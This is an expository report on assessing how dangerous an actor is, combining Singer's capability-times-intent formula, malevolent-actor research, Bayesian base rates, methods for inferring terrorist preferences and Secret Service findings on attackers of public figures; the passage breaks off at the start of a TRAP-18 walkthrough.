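# Estimating how dangerous an actor is from its preferences and capabilities

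## What it means to call an actor dangerous

Threat assessment means judging whether someone is likely to do serious harm. Intelligence services assess foreign states and terrorist groups. More recently, people who study global catastrophes have begun to assess would-be dictators, doomsday cults, and anyone else who might get hold of a very powerful technology. The assessor needs to know what the other party wants and what it can do, and the best-known way of combining the two is a formula from 1958.

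### Singer's formula

The American political scientist J. David Singer published the formula in an article on Cold War disarmament, *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, recounts what Singer wanted it for. A product is zero when either factor is zero, so there are two ways to stop one state from feeling threatened by another: remove the other state's weapons, or remove its wish to use them. Singer went for the weapons. He proposed that states hand them over to the custody of the United Nations instead of dismantling or converting them. The proposal went nowhere. On Greenhough's telling, the Cold War threat did eventually fall to zero, but through the other factor, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the hostile intent went with it. (The missiles were still there,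 of course, so that zero depended entirely on what the successor governments wanted.)

Greenhough, a former defence analyst, knew a shorter version of the formula, "threat = capability × intent". Singer's version describes what one government believes about another, so a government that overestimates both factors will perceive a large threat from a harmless neighbour. The shorter version is a claim about the danger itself, and it holds only if the estimates are right.

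The idea predates 1958. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, traces it back through CIA and British intelligence papers of the late 1940s to a 1936 American book on battlefield intelligence. It also appears in the US National Security Act of 1947, which defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreigners. Singer made the idea public and easy to remember. Vandepeer thinks analysts usually treated capability and intent as two headings to think under, not as quantities to multiply. They sometimes added opportunity (whether the actor gets a chance) and vulnerability (how exposed the target is).

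Some people take the multiplication of will and capability literally. Vandepeer quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote in 1998 that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". A practicum report published on a US Army site, T2COM (2025), rates an actor's will to attack the American homeland and its capability from 0 to 10 each, then multiplies the two to get a threat score out of 100. An armed group with a will of 8 and a capability of 3 would score 24, and a state with a will of 2 and a capability of 10 would score 20. The higher score does not establish that the group is more dangerous, and Vandepeer thinks the two-factor model is too simple for actors that are not states.

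### How the question reached catastrophic-risk research

Singer had governments and their arsenals in mind. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, started from three individuals, Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They define a malevolent person as someone with a highly elevated level of at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. They treat malevolence as a matter of degree, and everyone has a little of it.

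They argue that malevolent people often rise to power, perhaps more often than others do, because they crave power. Several of these rulers presided over the worst atrocities on record. A future ruler of the same kind, with much better technology, might make his rule permanent or cause suffering on a scale that no past dictator could. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

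Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that they can prove little of this. History shows at best a correlation between cruel leaders and mass death, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the deaths better. Historians may also notice cruelty mainly in leaders who did harm. In response, Althaus and Baumann cite autocrats such as Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who in their view used great power fairly well. These examples suggest that a leader's personality matters, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how much. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as the chance of war between great powers, "fairly weak".

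Much of the later discussion took place on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a website where people argue about how to do the most good. In May 2023 Jim Buhler wrote there about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do almost any intellectual work a human can. He thought most work on governing AGI was about carelessness and bad decisions, and that malevolence deserved attention of its own. A careless developer might cause extinction by accident, but a malevolent one would accept more risk of it or might even seek it, and would have more reason to lock his values into the system permanently. Buhler also gave reasons to doubt his own case. Ordinary security and governance might stop many of these people anyway, and outcomes about as bad could happen without malevolence. After a few weeks of work he was "quite uncertain", and he left a list of open questions,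 including which traits besides the Dark Tetrad should worry us (he suggested that unbending pride might be just as dangerous) and whether anyone could put probabilities on the various conditions and estimate the expected loss.

Callum Hinchcliffe and a co-author tried to say whom to worry about in a post of October 2023. They dropped personality as the starting point and profiled an actor by three factors:

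- preferences: what does the actor want, and how much closer to catastrophe would the world be if it got its way?
- willingness: how ready is it to act on those preferences, especially by extreme means such as hurting people?
- resources: what talent, money or AI components can it draw on?

A preference is risk-conducive if satisfying it would make a catastrophe more likely, and such preferences are graded by how directly they lead to one. Willingness to act is assessed separately because many people hold extreme views without acting on them. Resources can change fastest, since a small extremist group may find a billionaire to back it or steal a powerful system overnight.

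This is a modest piece of work, and its authors present it as one. It was their first research project, done on a tight timetable, and one of them later wrote that they had set aside too little time. They give no probabilities, order their list of neglected scenarios by intuition alone, and propose ranking actors by the three factors without a rule for combining them. They also did not test the profile on past cases to see whether it would have identified the right people. They add to Singer by dividing "intent" into wanting a terrible thing and being willing to do terrible things. Evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other.

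The field around these posts is still small. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is labelled "exploratory" and reports very little known work on the topic. The EA Forum's topic page of the same name suggests that malevolence is probably best regarded as a risk factor, which makes many other catastrophes more likely, rather than as a separate kind of risk.

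### The vocabulary

An actor is a person, group, organisation, state or AI system that can choose what to do. Its preferences are what it wants, including how it trades one outcome against another, and its willingness is how ready it is to take harmful action to get it. Security analysts call the combination of preferences and willingness "intent". Capability is what the actor can bring about with its own resources and the tools it can obtain. This is broader than "resources" in the 2023 profile because it includes powerful tools that a poor group could borrow or steal.

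Dangerousness is the expected harm from an actor over a stated period, given its intent, capability and opportunities. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The estimate needs a stated period because almost any actor can be expected to do more harm over thirty years than over one. Dangerousness is not a character trait, because it also depends on opportunities. For example, a good lock makes a burglar less dangerous without changing his character.

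"Threat" has two meanings. In Singer's tradition it means the product of capability and intent. Risk analysts use it more narrowly, for one of the three parts of the expected harm from an attack: threat (the probability that someone attacks), vulnerability (the probability that an attempted attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it succeeds). From here on, this report uses the narrow meaning, except when discussing Singer's formula. According to the Atlantic Council's *Risk Assessments Methodologies and Opportunities* (2020), American security agencies share no common language for risk, and even the Department of Defense has no formally recognised lexicon for it. The intelligence community, by contrast, has well-established frameworks for assessing threats, so policymakers find threat assessments easier to take in than risk assessments.

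### The actor, the event and the decision

People who ask "how worried should we be?" may be asking how dangerous some actor is, how likely some event is, or how much risk some decision carries. The answers to these three questions can be very different.

Suppose a militant group has a one in a thousand chance this year of carrying out an attack that kills 2,000 people, and would do no other harm. Its dangerousness for the year is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 expected deaths.

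The chance of an attack of that kind depends on all the groups that might carry one out. If forty such groups exist and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3.9%, and the expected deaths come to 80. An official who had studied only the first group, even perfectly, would underestimate the chance of a successful attack by a factor of nearly forty.

Suppose a minister can either arrest the first group, which prevents 2 expected deaths, or protect the likely targets well enough to halve every group's chance of success, which prevents 40. The risk of a decision is the difference between the expected harm if she makes it and the expected harm if she does not. If the two options cost about the same, protecting the targets is better, even though it leaves all forty groups at large with their intentions unchanged.

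People who wish nobody harm can also make an event more likely. In one scenario from the 2023 post, an employee of an AI laboratory leaks a model because he fears the concentration of power in corporate hands. In another, a group publishes its models openly to share the benefits. An assessor who looked only for bad intentions would miss both, although either might give someone else a dangerous capability.

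### Base rates and Bayes' rule

All three questions require estimating probabilities about people, and such estimates go wrong in a well-understood way. The base rate is how common something is in a population, before considering any details of the individual case. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. For example, P(acts | sign) is the probability that a person will act, given that he shows a certain warning sign. Bayes' rule relates conditional probabilities to base rates.

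Take 10,000 people who have made violent threats online, and suppose that 10 of them will go on to attack someone, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that 80% of the future attackers show the warning sign, as do 5% of everybody else. (These numbers are invented too.) The sign then turns up in 8 of the 10 attackers and in about 500 of the other 9,990. Of the roughly 508 people who show it, 8 will attack. In symbols:

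P(acts | sign) = P(sign | acts) × P(acts) / P(sign)

= (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

So the sign raises the probability about sixteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.6%. Even so, more than 98% of people who show the sign will never attack anyone, and two of the ten attackers never show it. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 20%, provided that it is separate evidence and not the first sign in a different form.

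The usual mistake is to confuse P(sign | acts), which is 80%, with P(acts | sign), which is 1.6%. The argument about dictators makes this mistake easy. Suppose every one of the worst mass murderers of the twentieth century was a narcissist. Somebody vetting a candidate for high office still needs to know how likely a narcissist in office is to commit mass murder, and that depends on how many narcissists have held high office without doing so. Hindsight, which Althaus and Baumann worry about, can also distort this estimate. If biographers look for cruelty mainly in leaders they already condemn, the sign will seem to separate the dangerous from the harmless better than it does.

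The base rate also depends on which population is counted. The rate among people who make threats online differs from the rate among members of armed groups, and the same person may belong to both. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero in every population, so the starting probability has to come from somewhere else. Part III of the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a primer on terrorism risk, covers applying Bayesian calculation in practice, where the inputs are rarely as precise as 80% and 5%.

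### The order of an assessment

The later steps below generally depend on the earlier ones, but assessors often have to return to those. For example, a group that acquires a new tool may start to want things it had never considered.

1. Fix the actor, the kind of harm and the period.
2. Judge what the actor wants, and whether getting it would bring a catastrophe closer.
3. Judge whether it would act on those preferences, and how far it would go.
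4. Judge what it can do, counting the tools it could obtain within the period.
5. Combine these judgements into an estimate of dangerousness.
6. Work out what the actor would actually choose, since it can see the defences and change its plans.
7. Extend the estimate to all the other actors who could cause the same event.
8. Put probabilities on the result, with honest ranges where there is no precedent to count.

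## Judging what an actor wants

### The orders of risk-conducive preferences

The three-factor profile of 2023 sorts risk-conducive preferences into numbered orders by how directly they lead to a catastrophe. It counts extinction as a catastrophe, and also "value lock-in", where one set of values rules the world permanently.

| Order | What happens if the actor gets its way | Examples |
|---|---|---|
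| 0 | The catastrophe itself | A doomsday cult wants humanity extinct; a regime or religious movement wants its values upheld for ever |
| 1 | A catastrophe becomes much more likely | A group wants to cut the human population radically, or to return everyone to tribal or farming life |
| 2 and above | A catastrophe becomes more likely by an indirect route | An actor wants to win a war, win elections, reduce crime or increase profit |

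The people in the top row aren't necessarily cruel. Some want humanity to end because they think we are destroying other species, and others because they want suffering to stop. People who want lock-in tend to assume their values are already perfect.

Order 2 preferences are too common to identify dangerous actors on their own. Every company wants profit and every party wants to win elections, so an assessor who watched every actor with an order 2 preference would be watching almost everyone. The researchers partly acknowledge this by qualifying their examples. They worry about an "overly strong" preference for winning elections, and about a wish to reduce crime if the actor takes extreme measures to monitor and control people. Both qualifications add something that the orders leave out. The first concerns how much the actor would sacrifice for its aim, and the second concerns the means it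 would use, which the profile covers separately under willingness.

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) defines malevolence much more narrowly, as something like valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. It expressly excludes a desire for paperclips (the stock example of an AI system that wrecks the world in pursuit of a silly goal). This definition gives an assessor a short list of people to worry about, but it misses the government that starts a nuclear war to avoid losing a conventional one. The post itself describes a similar scenario, in which a government that fears defeat steals the key parts of a powerful AI system and launches a last-ditch attack on the world. The government's preference, winning a war, is order 2. It is dangerous because it wants to win more than it wants everyone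 else to be safe.

Decision theorists measure the strength of a preference by the gambles a person would accept for it. Suppose two presidents both want to win an election, and both would hate a world war. Give losing the election in peacetime a value of 0, winning it a value of 1, and a war a value of −H, whoever wins. If a president can secure victory only by a step that carries a probability p of war, he can expect (1 − p) × 1 − p × H, and he takes the step if that comes to more than zero. So the largest p he would accept reveals H:

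H = (1 − p) / p

A president who would accept at most a 1 in 5 chance of war for a chance at victory thinks war is 4 times as bad as victory is good. One who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance thinks it is 999 times as bad. Both would rather avoid war, and both hold the same order 2 preference, but it matters which of them is in office. A man who tells a pollster that the planet would be better off without people, but would not give up a holiday to bring that about, holds an order 0 preference and is probably harmless.

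### People who would destroy everyone

Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, asked who would willingly destroy humanity if they had the means, and sorted these "omnicidal" agents by motive. Apocalyptic terrorists believe the world has to end for a better one to begin. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Radical environmentalists may want to save the biosphere by eliminating humans. Some people hold ethical theories on which extinction would be a kindness because it would end all suffering. Torres also included people with private grievances, such as Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote in his journal of wanting to kill mankind.

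These people would all share a single cell in the table of orders, but an assessor might want to separate them, as Torres's typology does, because different things could change their aims. An apocalyptic believer's aim depends on a prophecy, and he may revise it when the date passes. An argument might change an ethical extinctionist's mind. The school shooter's wish may disappear if his life improves. The typology has no category for a ruler who wants his values to last forever and so needs people alive to hold them. It also doesn't estimate how common the dangerous cases are, and nearly all of the many people who expect the end of the world do nothing to bring it about.

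### Dark traits and how psychologists measure them

A dark trait such as psychopathy or sadism changes how much weight a person gives other people's welfare in pursuing his goals, whatever they are. *What is malevolence?* (Althaus et al., 2024) defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing, or to fail to value it. In the terms used for the two presidents, a callous man has a small H, and a sadist may find some harms attractive in themselves. Such traits can also make an ordinary order 2 aim dangerous. Ambition is common and mostly tolerable, but an ambitious man who puts almost no weight on other people's lives will accept gambles that would horrify most people.

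Psychologists usually measure these traits with questionnaires. On the Short Dark Tetrad, people rate how much they agree with 28 statements, seven for each of the four traits. Other researchers think the traits share a core, a readiness to benefit oneself at other people's expense and to justify doing so, and have built scales for that core. Some items come close to measuring how much a person would suffer to hurt someone else. For example, on a spitefulness scale, people rate whether they would take a punch if somebody they disliked would then get two.

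Clinicians can assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total out of 40. North American clinicians commonly use 30 as the threshold for psychopathy.

Laboratory behaviour gives a third kind of evidence. In a 2013 experiment, Erin Buckels and colleagues let people blast an innocent opponent with unpleasant noise. Several dark personality traits predicted who would do it when it took no extra work. When people first had to do a boring task to earn the chance, only sadism predicted it. Adding the task helps measure how strongly people want to hurt someone, because it shows who will work for the chance, though here the work was a few minutes of tedium and the harm was a noise.

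People can lie on a questionnaire. It works fairly well on anonymous students who gain nothing by lying, but much less well on a candidate who knows that a high score will keep him from getting the job. Manipulative people have both a motive to lie and the skill to do it. Althaus and Baumann therefore proposed research into measures that a clever subject could not fake, but they did not have one. Dictators do not take these tests, so someone has to rate them from a distance, using biographies and speeches.

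### Reading an actor's statements

Some of what terrorist leaders publish is about what they want. Decision analysts normally identify a client's objectives by interviewing the client. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010) could not interview al-Qaeda, so in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* they drew its objectives from the writings and speeches of its members and spiritual leaders, mostly from 1998 to 2008.

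The analyst's main task is to separate the group's ends from its means by asking why it wants each thing it claims to want. If it wants one thing in order to get another, the first is a means. For example, a group might want money to recruit members, recruit members to carry out attacks, and carry out attacks to drive out a foreign power. If it wants something for its own sake, that is a fundamental objective. The analyst arranges these objectives in a hierarchy, with the fundamental ones at the top. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* extends the same approach to al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hezbollah. The distinction between means and ends matters for assessment because a group will swap one means for another quite readily, whereas its ends tend to last longer.

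John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether a model built from public information recovers what a group really wants. They chose two animal rights groups that used civil disobedience and were willing to talk. For each group, a research assistant read everything public, without contacting anyone inside, and modelled the group's objectives and the weight it gave to each. An insider from each group then supplied their own judgements.

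For the first group, the assistant listed ten objectives and the insider listed six, covering much the same concerns. Their ratings of the four types of campaign they had in common correlated at 0.81, though with four data points, chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero about one time in five. For the second group, the weights correlated at 0.59 and the ratings of seven campaigns at 0.58. The assistant and insider agreed on the best campaign but on little else. Even that agreement was not fully independent, because this insider used the assistant's list of objectives and campaign scores, and supplied only the weights and the attitudes to risk.

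The most useful result is that both assistants badly underestimated how much the groups cared about media attention. For the first group, the insider gave it 41% of the total weight and the assistant gave it 18%. For the second, the insider ranked it first, while the assistant ranked stopping illegal killing first. When John and Rosoff suggested that publicity was only a means to something else, both insiders insisted it was an end in itself. A campaigning group has an obvious reason not to advertise this goal, and it can omit it without lying by writing only about the animals.

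John and Rosoff do not assume that the insiders were right. Each was one person in a divided organisation, and earlier research had found that decision-makers can leave out almost half of their important objectives when an interviewer asks for them directly. Still, these groups had fairly little to hide, so the gap would probably be wider for a group planning mass murder.

### Recovering weights from a ranking

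Another approach is to ask people who study the actor. Intelligence analysts rarely know utility theory, and most would struggle to say what percentage of its concern a militant group devotes to symbolism. They can much more easily rank possible targets by how attractive the group would find them. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, use such rankings to infer how much weight the group gives to symbolism and its other concerns. They do this to predict where the group will attack, but the weights are also useful for judging what it values.

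They assume that a target's attractiveness is a weighted sum:

U = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₀Y

Each a is the target's score on one attribute, from 0 (worst for the attacker) to 1 (best), and each w is the weight the attacker gives to that attribute. The weights add up to 1. Y stands for whatever matters to the attacker that nobody has thought of, and w₀ is its weight.

This example uses three invented sites and two attributes, casualties and symbolic value, and omits Y for now. Casualties have weight w, and symbolic value has the remaining 1 − w.

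| Site | Casualties | Symbolic value | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | w |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1 − w |

An analyst can put bounds on w by ranking the sites, without naming a number. One who ranks them A, B, C must think w is above 0.6, because otherwise B would rank above A. One who ranks them B, A, C must think w is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a much narrower range for the same effort.

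With more sites and attributes, the algebra becomes too complicated to do by hand, so a computer estimates the weights by sampling. *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* (Wang, 2013) describes the procedure, which is called probabilistic inversion. The computer draws many random sets of weights and works out the ranking that each one implies. It then adjusts how much each draw counts until every site lands in every place as often as the experts put it there, while changing the original distribution as little as possible. With one expert, it keeps only the draws that reproduce his ranking. If every value of w is equally likely at the start, the ranking A, B, C leaves w spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, with an average of 0.8. If two experts out of three give that ranking and the third gives B, A, C, the average is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.55, or about 0.72. The experts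 don't have to reach a consensus, because the method represents their disagreement as a wider spread of possible weights.

Suppose an analyst ranks the sites A, C, B. A ranks above B only if w is above 0.6, and C ranks above B only if w is below 0.4, so no value of w produces this ranking. Either the analyst has made a mistake or he knows something about B that the table omits, perhaps that the group's own supporters live next door. Y represents such omitted factors. In this example, the ranking becomes possible only when Y has a little over 9% of the total weight.

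Wang and Bier use the weight on Y, the unknown attribute, to test whether they have listed enough attributes. They invented two experts, each with a partial ranking of ten American urban areas, and first tried to explain the rankings using only population and expected property loss. Adding air and bridge traffic reduced the weight on Y from 40% to 18% for the second expert, but only from 31% to 24% for the first, so the first expert's ranking depended on something else. Because the experts were invented, this checks only the arithmetic. Real experts may all be wrong about an adversary in the same way, and the method would then produce a distribution of weights that looks credible but reflects their error.

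The same reasoning applies to past choices. If the group attacked A when it could have attacked B, and thought both attacks equally likely to succeed, then w is probably above 0.6. If it instead expected a 90% chance of success at A and only 50% at B, it would prefer A whenever 0.9w exceeds 0.5 × 0.6, which means whenever w is above one third. An assessor who ignores this difference in expected success can overestimate how much the group values A.

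An actor's weights can also change over time. Models of terrorist decisions generally assume constant preferences, but Sri Bhashyam (2014), in *In The Opponent's Shoes*, doubts that this is realistic. She ran an experiment on how anger affects the priority people give to self-destructive objectives, and she and a co-author built a model in which outside events change a group's weights. They illustrated it with the period before the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In the three-site example, a fall in w from 0.7 to 0.45 after some humiliation would change the ranking from A, B, C to B, C, A. An estimate made before the event would then put first the site that the group now favours least. The model treats the group as one person, so it cannot represent a change of aims caused by one faction ousting another.

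### The signals that leaders and analysts use

International relations theorists usually deal with deception by ignoring statements that any actor could easily make and watching for actions that a deceiver would be reluctant to take. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a rival state is expansionist. The rival declares that it wants peace. Peaceful and expansionist states would both declare this, so the probability stays at 50%. Then the rival withdraws its army from a neighbouring country. If 60% of peaceful states would do that in its position, but only 10% of expansionist ones, the probability that it is expansionist falls to about 14%.

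*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines whether governments reason like this. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She sorted perceived intentions into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic state would like to but backs off when the likely losses look high, and a status quo state wants only to keep its position.

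Keren Yarhi-Milo tested two established theories against one of her own. According to the first, observers judge intentions from military capability, especially from build-ups and reductions. According to the second, they judge from costly behaviour such as invasions, withdrawals and arms treaties. Her own theory, the selective attention thesis, is that different observers use different evidence. Political leaders attend to vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting the other leader, and to whatever seems significant given their existing beliefs. Intelligence organisations rely on what they know best, which is usually the enemy's weapons.

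President Carter and two of his senior officials drew different conclusions from the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia in 1978. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser and the most suspicious of the three from the start, decided that it was part of a larger design. That February he sent Carter a table that divided Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities. Carter grew warier but broadly agreed with Vance.

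When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. The invasion was certainly costly, but Yarhi-Milo thinks it also affected Carter personally. He had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna that June and believed they had reached an understanding, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance had the same information, but he called the invasion an aberration and still regarded the Soviet Union as opportunistic.

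Her earlier chapter in Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011) briefly covers the other two cases. British ministers knew how fast Germany was rearming, but this did not fundamentally change their view of what Hitler wanted. Their view began to shift in December 1938, after reports of a possible German attack in western Europe, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia the following March confirmed the shift. Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union after Mikhail Gorbachev eased his treatment of dissidents, signed a missile treaty and pulled out of Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, was not persuaded, since he thought the Soviets had left Afghanistan only because they could not win.

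Weinberger's theory would imply that an expansionist state in trouble is nearly as likely to withdraw as a peaceful one. In the numerical example, if the probabilities were 55% and 60%, the same withdrawal would lower the probability of expansionism only from 50% to 48%. So a costly signal is informative only to someone who already believes that the other type of actor would not send it. Yarhi-Milo thinks real leaders revise their beliefs less systematically than this, and that some fail to update even on evidence they ought to find informative.

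In that 2011 chapter, she concluded that leaders judge intentions mainly from behaviour. By 2013 she gave more weight to how vivid information is and to prior beliefs, which explain why Carter and Vance could disagree about the same invasion. Neither version shows who was right. She deliberately left that open because answering it would require knowing what the Soviet and Nazi leaders intended at the time.

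Unlike the politicians, American intelligence agencies in the late 1970s judged Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet military strength, and made almost no use of Soviet actions other than armament. They argued that Soviet policy would grow more assertive as the military balance moved in Moscow's favour. They disagreed about Soviet aims in line with their views of Soviet strength. Agencies that rated the forces highly expected aggression, while those that rated them lower expected moderation.

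Singer's formula multiplies an estimate of capability by a separate estimate of intent, so an agency that infers intent from capability counts capability twice. Suppose it doubles its estimate of an enemy's forces and raises its estimate of hostile intent in proportion. Its estimate of the threat will quadruple, even though it has learned nothing new about what the enemy wants.

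## Judging whether an actor would act

An assessor who knows what an actor wants still has to judge whether it would act. Most of the evidence on willingness to act concerns individuals, because researchers have studied thousands of prisoners and psychiatric patients and a few dozen assassins, but have no comparable sample of governments or doomsday cults.

### From a view to an act

A person can tell a pollster that violence is justified without risking anything. To attack someone, he also has to think that he should do it himself, believe that it would achieve something, accept prison or death, and keep preparing without losing his nerve. Each condition leaves only a fraction of the people who met the previous one, so the number left soon becomes very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people approve of violence for some cause. If a tenth of them think they should commit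 it themselves, a tenth of those think it would work, a twentieth of those would accept prison or death, and a tenth of those start preparing, only 5 people are left.

Assessors therefore look for movement. A man who has held the same violent opinions for ten years has given little sign that he will act on them. One who has started to track a politician's schedule has given a much stronger sign, because few harmless people go to that trouble. (Journalists and autograph hunters do, so an investigator still has to ask why.)

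Background and personality may be less useful than they seem for judging whether someone with radical views would act on them. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 meta-analysis in which Wolfowicz and colleagues found that similar factors predicted both radical attitudes and violent extremist behaviour. A factor that makes people more likely to hold radical views will not necessarily identify the few who become violent.

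### The Exceptional Case Study Project

The US Secret Service has to decide which of the many people with an unhealthy interest in the president might try to kill him. In 1992 it began the Exceptional Case Study Project, a five-year study of people who had attacked, or nearly attacked, public figures. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) sets out the findings for state and local police.

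The project covered all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or to have come close, between 1949 and 1996. Sixty-seven acted alone and 16 belonged to groups. They made 74 attacks and near-attacks, of which 25 targeted presidents and 14 targeted film, sports and media celebrities. The researchers gathered court, medical and social-service records on each person and interviewed 24 of them.

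The study found no profile of an assassin. The subjects' ages ranged from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had arrest records for violent crime. Almost all had grievances, about two-thirds were socially isolated, and more than half had been through a major upheaval in the previous year, such as a bereavement or losing a job. But many people who never attack anyone also have grievances and recent upheavals, so these features alone can't identify an attacker.

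The subjects were more alike in their behavior. Hardly any acted on impulse. They developed the idea of an attack over weeks, months or years, while they read about earlier assassins, compared possible targets and worked out how to get close to one. Almost half had a history of delusional ideas, but few of those ideas led directly to an attack, and most of the mentally ill subjects could still plan.

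Few of the would-be assassins had purely political motives. Some wanted fame, some wanted revenge, and some hoped that the police would kill them. Those who wanted fame often considered a governor or a member of Congress before settling on the president, because attacking the president would bring more attention. One man who was jailed for trying to kill the president said he would otherwise have voted for him, so an investigator who looked only for hatred of the president would have missed this man.

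Motives may also change between generations. Molly Amman of the FBI and a co-author repeated the Secret Service's study for 58 attackers from 1995 to 2015. They found almost no desire for fame among them, as the co-author recounts in Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*. Some of the difference may come from the method, because they used public information while the Secret Service had interviews and confidential records.

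Fein and Vossekuil regard someone as a potential assassin if he thinks an attack is a desirable, acceptable or effective way to reach a goal. The danger grows if he has or develops the ability to carry it out. Their investigator asks about four things:

- the person: how has he coped with unbearable stress before?
- events: what has happened to him lately, and could it happen again?
- the situation: do the people around him condone violence, ignore the signs, or tell him to stop?
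- the target: how exposed is it, and how well does he know its habits?

Behavioural threat assessment treats an actor's willingness to act as something that can rise or fall within months. A new job or a firm talk with a brother may lower it.

The project's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of other people with an unusual interest in a public figure. Fein and Vossekuil write that police and private security officers deal with thousands of such people every year. The project found 83 attackers and near-attackers in almost half a century.

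### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by saying he will hurt someone, and poses a threat if he is on the way to doing it. Many people who make threats never pose one, and the project showed that people who pose a threat often don't make one first. None of the 43 subjects who attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 subjects had threatened either the target or a law enforcement agency.

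Two-thirds of them, however, had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Police who wait for threatening letters will therefore miss most of these people, and would have a better chance of finding them if they gave worried relatives someone to call.

A direct threat can still be strong evidence of danger. Suppose that 8 of the 83 made direct threats and that one adult in 10,000 ever threatens a public figure. Someone who makes a threat would then be nearly a thousand times as likely to attack as the average adult, but still very unlikely to do so. If one adult in 1,000 talks to friends about such an attack, someone who does would be about 670 times as likely to attack as the average adult. At these invented rates, a direct threat is the stronger sign, but far fewer attackers make one. Fein and Vossekuil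 advise police to investigate threats, and point out that a prompt response may have stopped some of the people who made them.

### Unaided judgement, scores and checklists

An assessor can combine what he learns in his head, with a formula, or with a checklist that leaves the conclusion to him.

Psychologists call the first method clinical or unaided judgement. A psychiatrist reads the file, talks to the patient and forms an opinion. He can take anything into account, but a colleague with the same file may weigh the evidence differently, and neither can easily explain how he weighed it.

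Actuarial scoring fixes both the items and their weights in advance. A simple scale might give a prisoner 3 points for earlier violence, 2 for being under 25 and 1 for having no job to go to. If 40% of past prisoners with 5 points committed another violent crime within four years, the scale assigns a new prisoner with 5 points a probability of 40%. Two clerks with the same facts will get the same answer. But the score doesn't reflect anything the scale's designers left out, such as the prisoner's announcement last week that he intends to kill his brother-in-law. *Clinical versus actuarial judgments* argues for combining the methods, partly on the grounds that a person can notice rare events and aspects of an offender's demeanour that a formula misses.

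In structured professional judgement, trained assessors rate a fixed list of risk factors and then decide for themselves whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The list keeps them from forgetting things, but they can still let one alarming fact outweigh everything else.

For years the evidence that risk assessment tools beat unaided judgement was weaker than it looked. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinical opinion. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore analysed only studies that compared tools with unaided judgement directly, and found 31, covering 45,673 judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent,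 sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did, and they still did so after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

But their result concerns total scores, and an assessor who uses structured professional judgement is supposed to consider more than the total. Most specialists in extremism prefer the structured method anyway, because an actuarial scale needs many past cases to set its weights, and extremist attacks are rare. They also doubt that risk is simply the sum of the risk factors.

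### Working through the TRAP-18

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, for people who might commit terrorism alone. Ten of its 18 items, called "distal characteristics", describe longer-term features of a person's life. The other eight, called "proximal warning behaviours", suggest that the person may be getting close to an attack.

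1. Gather information from interviews, records, online posts and people who know the subject, and note where each piece came from.

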